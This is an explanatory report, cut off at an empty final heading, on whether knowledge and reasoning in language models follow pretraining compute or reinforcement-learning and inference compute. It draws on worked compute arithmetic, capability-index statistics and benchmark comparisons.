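# Whether different AI abilities follow pretraining compute or post-training compute

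## Pretraining, post-training and how their compute is counted

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through two stages of training before release and use more computation each time they answer a question. Researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and often average many scores into one.

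Suppose two models have the same average score, and each then gains five points. One developer repeated pretraining, the first stage of training, on a larger scale. The other kept the first stage unchanged and did more reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success. A hospital wants to use one of the models for questions about rare drug interactions, and nobody has tested either on anything similar. Do the equal averages give any reason to expect equal results?

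They do if a single general ability lies behind all the scores, the assumption behind a capability index, which is a published figure for a model's overall level. The two-input account instead holds that knowledge of facts follows the computation spent on the first stage, while checkable reasoning follows reinforcement learning and the computation spent on answering. If so, the hospital should prefer the model with the larger first stage. Or the first stage may set the level of every ability, with later training mostly bringing out what is already there. Testing these answers requires knowing what went into a model, which is harder to count than it may seem.

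### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from those before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming conventions and much else, because these help it predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes the model's intelligence to this stage and says the industry's other methods mostly harness it.

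Everything after that is post-training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the usual order, in which supervised fine-tuning comes first and reinforcement learning second. Fine-tuning, most commonly instruction tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning uses a different method, in which the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training material therefore changes as the model changes.

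In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers. For a competition mathematics problem, the model might write sixteen attempts, each with a page or more of working, and the program compares each final number with the correct one. If five attempts are right, training makes the steps in those five more probable and the steps in the other eleven less probable. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, comparing them provides no training signal, so developers look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

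A finished model also uses compute to answer questions. This inference compute grows with the length of the model's written reasoning and the number of attempts it makes, and a tester can increase it without retraining the model. But a model gains more from a long answer if it was trained on long problems with reinforcement learning.

### Compute, loss and effective compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. This total is an input to training and does not measure how well the training went.

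Pretraining loss is a result. It is the average error of a base model in predicting text that the developer held out of its training. If the model gives the correct token number *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, then over *n* tokens

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity and loss are therefore the same number, and lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it is a clean measure of pretraining but does not measure post-training.

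OpenAI has published such losses for 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a commentary for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, it falls as much in five months as it previously did in three years.

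The held-out text in this series came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the company measured how well its models predict code and the writing around it. A model could improve at that without learning more about, say, medieval history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that losses are hard to compare between model families because they vary with the training data and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits the same page into 10% fewer tokens than another, the same total error gives a loss per token about 11% higher. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this.

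Effective compute is the number of operations that a fixed, older method would have needed to reach the same result. If a new method reaches a certain loss with a third of the operations the older method needs, a run of 10^25 operations with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25. This corrects for advances in method, which have greatly reduced the compute needed for a given level of capability, so that a raw count of operations understates newer models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 such advances in the pretraining of two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

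This correction requires choosing a measure on which old and new methods count as equal. If the measure is loss, effective compute is little more than loss in other units. If it is a set of benchmark scores, effective compute is calculated from the same scores it is supposed to explain, so a close fit between the two would prove very little.

### A worked example

Rough arithmetic is enough to show how the inputs compare in size. Take a model with *N* = 70 billion parameters. Producing one token takes about 2*N* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Learning from a token costs more, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about another 4*N*. Pretraining on *D* tokens therefore uses about 6*ND* operations. For 15 trillion tokens:

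6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

In reinforcement learning the model must first write the text it will learn from. Sampling a token costs 2*N* and updating on it 6*N*, so the total is about 8*N*. For one trillion tokens:

8 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 5.6 × 10^23 operations,

or about 9% of the pretraining run. To draw level with pretraining, the developer would need more than 11 trillion tokens of practice. Even one trillion is a great deal. It amounts to 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and every one of them needs a task with a reliable check.

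A single answer of 10,000 tokens costs

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^4 = 1.4 × 10^15 operations.

About 4.5 billion such answers would use as many operations as the pretraining run. Answering one question takes so little compute that a tester can use a hundred times as much, so a score on a reasoning test means little unless the inference budget is reported with it.

These rules are approximate and leave out the extra computation that attention requires on very long texts. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only those parameters. Operations also don't translate directly into money, because sampling tends to leave chips idle more of the time than pretraining does. As a result, 9% of the operations may well take more than 9% of the chip-hours.

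A harder problem is that an operation can provide different amounts of information in pretraining and post-training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that on the hardest tasks, reinforcement learning provides something like a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. In pretraining, every token has a correct answer to learn from, whereas an attempt at one of these tasks may take more than a million tokens and give only a pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most one bit of information, a maximum it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time; at a success rate of one in ten, it carries 0.47 bits on average.

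The research group Epoch AI found what looks like the opposite. OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, by giving its earlier model GPT-4o a small amount of reasoning training, and o1 then did far better on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The two findings are compatible because the number of bits in a training signal limits how much a model can learn from it, but doesn't determine how much that learning raises benchmark scores. A few bits about which lines of reasoning succeed may greatly improve the scores of a model that already knows the mathematics. Epoch AI's comparison also used o1 at its high setting, with long answers, so some of the gain came from inference compute rather than training. In either case, a single total of training operations describes a model poorly.

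### When the inputs came apart

For years, using total training compute caused few problems because pretraining made up nearly all of it. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* could therefore recommend that regulators count only the pretraining run, which also meant they would not need a new measurement after every round of fine-tuning.

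That changed around September 2024 with the techniques behind reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost a hundredth as much. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. For example, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, a developer could match it with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training that used the new techniques. The tenfold figure is rough, and Epoch AI notes that it varies with the benchmark. If the two-input account is right, the savings should vary a lot, from large on mathematics to small on recall of facts.

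GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the first in its line that probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because post-training offered a better return on each additional dollar than pretraining, and OpenAI could not yet do it at the scale of GPT-4.5. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks, the tasks take time to design, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors whose models were better at coding. So it scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model, which beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. The comparison covers only the final training run, and with experiments included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

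Other evidence also suggests that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in this period. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that its gains over 18 months came from post-training alone. Mowshowitz sees little difference in the published losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He also sees pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3. If he is right, the claim about a shared base model can only hold for the earlier GPT-5 models.

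Neither trend could go on for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it after that would mean tripling a large part of the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6. According to OpenAI's figures, pretraining loss has also been falling quickly since February 2026. With both inputs rising together, it is harder to tell which one a newer model's scores reflect, so the models of 2024 and 2025 are better evidence.

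### What laboratories disclose

The leading companies mostly keep their models' inputs private, which makes it hard to relate scores to inputs. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no direct report of training compute for any of the leading models. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and researchers cannot make an estimate at all for about half of all models.

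In December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave an upper limit on its training compute. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov used an estimate about a quarter of his earlier guess, which was 3 × 10^26 operations for pretraining the Opus 4 models alone. The limit helps correct such guesses, but it combines pretraining and post-training in one number.

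Figures for whole companies are more plentiful. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) breaks down the research part. Safety work took about 6% of it in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research led by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, since both kinds of work could involve either. Research budgets are also a bad proxy for what went into a particular model. Epoch AI found that final training runs account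 for only a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

There is very little information on how compute is split between the stages. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small beside pretraining. The only explicit statement from a developer seems to come from Cursor, which makes programming tools. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold for its model Composer 1.5, until post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If that is right, the old ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of pretraining has reversed in at least one case, though a specialised coding model is weak evidence of how compute is split for general-purpose models.

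### Two kinds of benchmark

On a knowledge-heavy benchmark, the main obstacle is knowing the facts. A typical question would be "Which enzyme is deficient in classic phenylketonuria?" The answer is phenylalanine hydroxylase. If the model's parameters don't encode that association after training, even long reasoning will seldom supply it.

A verifiable-reasoning benchmark asks questions that take several steps to answer and whose answers a program can check. For example, it might ask how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but by neither 2 nor 3. There are 142 multiples of 7, of which 71 are even and 47 are multiples of 3. Subtracting both groups removes 23 numbers twice, so adding those back leaves 47. The facts involved are elementary. The typical mistake is forgetting to add back the 23, which more careful working or a second attempt may catch. A program could check the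 name of the enzyme just as easily, so the two kinds of benchmark differ in what makes their questions hard, not in how they are marked.

Many well-known tests mix recall and reasoning. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. A question might name a starting compound and three reagents and ask for the final product. Answering it requires recalling what each reagent does, then reasoning through three changes to the molecule without losing track of an atom. Epoch AI found that o1 scored well above GPT-4o on several tests after very little extra training, including GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's hardest questions. o1 probably made better use of the chemistry GPT-4o had already learned, rather than learning much new chemistry, but we can't confirm this from the overall score. A rise on GPQA isn't evidence that ability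 follows either pretraining or post-training compute until someone sorts the questions by what makes them hard.

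## The view that one general ability explains the scores

If one ability explained the scores on all benchmark questions, nobody would need to sort the questions by what makes them hard. The idea of a single ability comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain this. Similarly, language models that lead on mathematics tend to lead on coding and science questions. If one ability is responsible, the hospital choosing between two models with equal averages has no reason to ask how the developers trained them.

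### Building a capability index

A plain average of scores is a poor measure of ability, because models take different tests and 30% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a solution from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. They give each model one ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between ability and difficulty:

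expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability passes that point.

Only the scores are known at the start. The computer begins with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, calculates the scores these values would produce, and adjusts them all together to reduce the squared differences from the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models link their tests.

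The scores don't determine the scale, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI, which publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), therefore picks two reference points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI changed the fitting method in November 2026 to get better estimates of uncertainty. The new method fits the same curve. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so if the index follows either of them, that isn't built into the method.

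Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks that make a convenient example. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected scores are

WeirdML: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%

ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%.

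At an ability of 140, the expected scores are 39% and about 25%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that level the formula gives more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can no longer separate the strongest models.

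A model's scores on different benchmarks rarely imply the same ability. Suppose a model gets 59% on WeirdML and 50% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone implies an ability of 150, and the ARC-AGI score implies 145.4. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, the least-squares estimate is about 146, close to the ARC-AGI figure because that score changes more with ability. An ability of 146 predicts 51% on WeirdML and 53% on ARC-AGI, so the model scores 8 points higher than predicted on WeirdML and 3 points lower on ARC-AGI. If one ability explains the scores, differences like these should be small and show no pattern.

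Predictions based on one ability number per model fit benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that they accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and for 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. The ability estimates also tracked the length of software task that a model can complete, which was not in the data, more closely than a typical single benchmark did. Still, Ho and colleagues call it obviously untrue that one number captures everything a model can do, and say they assumed it mainly for simplicity. The view requires only that one number be a useful approximation, including for models with unusual training.

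### Correlations and principal components

Epoch AI also checked whether pairs of benchmarks rank the same models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median for pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI's text elsewhere gives 15) was 0.73. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones, so a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics nearly as well as a second mathematics test would. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI takes this as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities.

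But none of those categories covers knowledge. Mathematics, coding and reasoning tests mostly pose problems that take several steps, so the two-input account also predicts that their scores will correlate.

Principal component analysis uses the scores from all the benchmarks together. With two benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, each model is a dot on a graph with one score on each axis. If the two scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud, and the first principal component is the line along its length. A model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as far as possible. The second component is at right angles to the first and covers as much of the remaining spread as possible. With more benchmarks the cloud has more dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

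The share of variance that the first component captures depends on the correlations. If *k* standardised tests all correlate with one another at *r*, it is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If seventeen tests all correlated with one another at 0.73, the first component would account for 75% of the variance in their scores. Several studies report similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a first component that accounts for 79% on twelve benchmarks.

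In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance, probably because the tests are more varied and include video and computer use. All its weights are positive, so a model scores higher on this component by improving on almost any of the tests. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, the weights range only from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI compared the components' sizes with those in random data of the same shape to see which were more than chance. The second component was of borderline significance, and the rest were consistent with noise.

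This is the best statistical evidence for a general ability. But the way Epoch AI prepared the data, though reasonable for its purpose, left little chance of finding a separate dimension for knowledge or for inference compute, even if both exist. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created since 2023, which leaves out older tests of recall such as TriviaQA and MMLU. Where a model had several reasoning settings, it took the highest score, which removes most of the variation due to inference compute. It also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, assuming that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on others.

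### The effect of release dates

Two unrelated abilities that both improved every year would correlate strongly across models released over a long period, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both grow with age. This may explain the correlation between language models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, and some of its tests include models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

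To test how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from release dates, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. When Zhu made a similar adjustment for 96 model configurations on a July 2026 leaderboard, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range includes no fall at all. Release dates therefore account for some of the agreement between benchmarks, but not most of it.

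The agreement between scores that remains after adjusting for release date need not come from one ability either. Developers often release models of several sizes together, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The smallest has usually had less compute of every kind, so it will tend to do worse on every test, whatever the tests measure. Adjusting for date doesn't remove this difference, because the models have the same release date.

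### The second component

Epoch AI's second component has high weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, carrying out office tasks or operating a computer. It has negative weights on two vision tests and on the hardest FrontierMath problems. This combination puzzled the analyst who found it until a colleague said "it's Claude". The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

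This component is unlikely to reflect reinforcement-learning compute. The bottom five models include two versions of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, as well as o4-mini and GPT-5, which had far more reinforcement learning. If the component followed such training, GPT-4o would be far from o4-mini and GPT-5. Epoch AI's explanation, that Anthropic has put more effort into coding agents than into advanced mathematics, fits better.

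The difference between developers has persisted, although the component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope and re-estimate only the models' abilities, using tests from one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the Claude models are mostly above their general index on software and below it on mathematics, though the mathematics gap was within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a higher general index than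 Claude Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but a lower software index (164 to 167).

No single ranking can produce both of those results. But the gaps are a few points on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, and someone who believes in a general ability can accept them as differences in emphasis. The domain indices can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software since reasoning models arrived, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the general index's pace. Researchers also haven't settled how many smaller dimensions there are. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), for instance, predicts left-out scores better with four dimensions than with one, but needs extra assumptions to identify the four.

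### Deep and contingent worlds

A large first component shows that abilities have risen together, but not why. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain it. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, and developers raise them all because customers want models that do everything. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

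Benchmark scores can look much the same whether models have one general ability or several separate ones. Suppose knowledge and reasoning are entirely separate, and each rises by one point for every unit of money spent on it. Three developers have budgets of 2, 4 and 6 units and split them evenly, so their models score 1, 2 and 3 on both knowledge and reasoning. The correlation is perfect, and the first principal component captures all the variance, exactly as it would if there were one ability. The scores can reveal two abilities only if a developer splits its budget unevenly. If the third developer spends 1 unit on knowledge and 5 on reasoning, its model scores 1 and 5, and a single number no longer describes both scores.

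Until reasoning models appeared, most developers split their compute in roughly the same way, with nearly all of it going to pretraining. Scores from those years would therefore have risen together whether the abilities are inherently linked or were linked only by that shared split, and testing more models from the period wouldn't show which is true. Krakauer ran the analysis separately by period on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The share would fall like this if the link depended on how developers split their compute, but the later group contains only four models, too few to rule out chance.

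In psychology, Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations Spearman found between test scores could arise without general intelligence, if each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of those skills. Language benchmarks share skills too, if only because they all require a model to understand the question and answer in the required form.

Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. Even the spending isn't decisive, since training on specialised tasks might improve others as well. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the scores still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

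The two-input account describes a contingent world, in which abilities depend on two main investments. The view that pretraining sets the level of every ability is closer to the deep world, in which one general ability explains the scores. It adds that this ability comes from pretraining, whereas the general-ability view alone doesn't specify a source.

### What follows when the training mix changes

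If there is one general ability, the mix of training matters only through how much of that ability it produces. Two models with the same index should have the same expected score on every test, whether they got there by pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers. The logistic formula also makes a more exact prediction. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. When ability rises, the log-odds on each benchmark rise by that benchmark's slope times the gain in ability. The log-odds on ARC-AGI should therefore rise about 2.6 times as much as those on WeirdML, whatever caused the gain in ability. A round of reinforcement learning that greatly improved competition mathematics scores but did not change recall scores would contradict this, unless the recall test was already near its ceiling or floor.

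The view is, however, consistent with a change in how fast scores rise. Ho and colleagues found that extrapolating the index's trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, and that the models behind the faster rise were all reasoning models. Supporters of the view can say that reinforcement learning turned out to be a more efficient way to raise general ability.

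The prediction about equal indices is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores for models up to late 2025. Seven of these models have an index between 136.2 and 136.9 and a score on the OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test.

| Model | Long reasoning before answering | Index | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 136.22 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 136.30 | 29% |
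| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | No | 136.21 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 136.25 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 136.49 | 38% |
| o1-mini (high) | Yes | 136.82 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Yes | 136.43 | 51% |

If one general ability explained performance, these mathematics scores would be nearly equal, but they range from 22% to 51%, with both reasoning models at the top. GPT-4.5, which had a very large pretraining run, scores 9 points below o1-mini. Because the mathematics scores count toward the index, the reasoning models must have done worse on other parts of it to get similar index scores.

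The two-input account would lead us to expect that pattern, but seven models are not many, and results on another mathematics test count against the account. On FrontierMath, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the problems and o1-mini 1%. Perhaps those problems need specialised knowledge that a small model lacks. That explanation is plausible, but it is easy to come up with after seeing the scores.

Epoch AI's list also includes a case where only inference compute changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the OTIS Mock AIME when it answered directly and 78% when it could first write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, and its index rose from 138.1 to 142.5. If the index measures one ability, the model should also recall rare drug interactions better when it reasons first. The list can't show whether it does, because all three benchmarks in the list are mathematics tests.

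## The view that knowledge follows pretraining and reasoning follows later compute

If knowledge follows pretraining and reasoning follows later compute, then reasoning before answering should hardly improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall of rare drug interactions, even if it helps a lot with competition mathematics. That recall should improve with more pretraining but not with more reinforcement learning.

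### The account as two equations

Let *K* be a model's score on knowledge-heavy benchmarks and *R* its score on verifiable-reasoning benchmarks. The account then amounts to

*K* = *a* + *b* log(pretraining compute)

*R* = *c* + *d* log(pretraining compute) + *e* log(reinforcement-learning compute) + *f* log(inference compute).

With base-10 logarithms, each coefficient is the gain from a tenfold increase in that input. Suppose *b* is 10, *d* is 5 and *e* is 8. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute then adds 10 points to knowledge and 5 to reasoning, while a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 8 points to reasoning and nothing to knowledge. Gains can't stay this steady near 0% or 100%, so it is safer to express *K* and *R* as log-odds. The second equation is also undefined for a model with no reinforcement learning, because zero has no logarithm. It also adds the effects of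 the last two inputs separately, although long answers help more after reinforcement learning on long problems.

In the strong version of the account, *d* is close to zero, so pretraining compute makes little or no difference to reasoning. This can't be true of all models, since one with almost no pretraining couldn't parse the question, but it could be true of models above some minimum amount of pretraining. In the weak version, *d* is positive, and the claim is only that reinforcement learning and inference compute matter for reasoning and hardly at all for knowledge.

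Even the weak version conflicts with the view that one general ability explains the scores, because on that view the log-odds of *K* and *R* rise in the same ratio whichever input a developer increases.

### Room for facts

A model can recall a fact only if it met the fact in training and had room to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that room by inventing up to 20 million people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, turned these into short biographies, and trained models on nothing else. Nobody can say how many bits of knowledge a real encyclopaedia contains, but random attributes are easy to count. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, one person's details take

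log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits.

Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the facts about roughly four million of these people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Real models of that size store much less, partly because most facts are rare and mixed in with a lot of worthless text. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven of every eight training tokens junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for useful facts that appeared 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with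 a special token at the start, as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. Two models with the same pretraining compute can therefore store different amounts of knowledge if one developer chooses or labels its text better.

More training cannot make up for too few parameters either. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its size but levels off as training repeats the facts. A model given 10% more facts than its estimated limit still had not learned them all after 3,000 passes.

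*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures knowledge of real facts with 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The easiest ask about well-known people and places, and many of the hardest ask for a little-cited computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li tested 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and model size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. If developers increase training text in step with model size, ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute, so *b* would be about 8 points.

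Li's way of choosing questions produced some of that close fit. Li sorted the questions by which of six models, arranged by size, could answer them, and dropped the about 15% that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that didn't go through this filter, also follow model size closely, though Li had them for only ten models.

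A model's capacity to store facts depends on its total number of parameters, including those that a mixture-of-experts model leaves idle for each token. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in Li's scores and active parameters for 41%. Pretraining compute is only a rough proxy for this capacity, because it depends only on the active parameters, and two such models with the same pretraining compute can have very different capacities.

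Li also estimated how fast scores rose from one month's releases to the next among open-weight models of the same size.

| Benchmark | Models | Gain per month at fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 |

The benchmarks that need the most reasoning improved fastest, and the two that test only recall barely changed. The two-input account predicts this split, but the scores don't show which stage of training improved performance on GPQA. Better pretraining text may account for part of that gain.

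The flat recall scores are also slight evidence against the view that knowledge follows pretraining compute. By 2025, developers were training models of a given size on far more text than in 2023, which raised pretraining compute, but recall did not improve. Knowledge seems to depend more on the number of parameters than on the amount of pretraining compute.

### Why thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact

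Li estimates that a small university could plausibly have been founded in any of about 500 years, so the exact year carries about 9 bits of information. A model can narrow the range by reasoning about the region's history. Beyond that, the year must be in the parameters or the question, because it can't be deduced from other facts. The model could list all 500 years, including the right one, but it couldn't identify which was right. In a counting problem, by contrast, it can check each attempt by a second method.

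Many facts are less arbitrary than this. A model that had never seen the name of the enzyme missing in phenylketonuria might work it out from the disease's name and some biochemistry. Reasoning can also help a model retrieve a fact it has stored but doesn't produce straight away.

Li tested 30 models with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 of them and by 2.3 points on average, and the benefit vanished on the most obscure questions. But some gains were much larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, slightly more than a tenfold increase in parameters typically brings, and its accuracy on the second most obscure level rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. So inference compute affects recall in at least some models, and a knowledge equation that leaves it out is too simple.

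Post-training can also lower a knowledge score without removing any knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of Li's questions correctly, while Opus 4.8 answered only 61.9%. Li attributes most of the drop to Opus 4.8 declining to answer when unsure, which counts the same as a wrong answer. A comparison of one model's recall before and after reasoning training would have to account for changes in how often it declines to answer.

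### What a pass or a fail can teach

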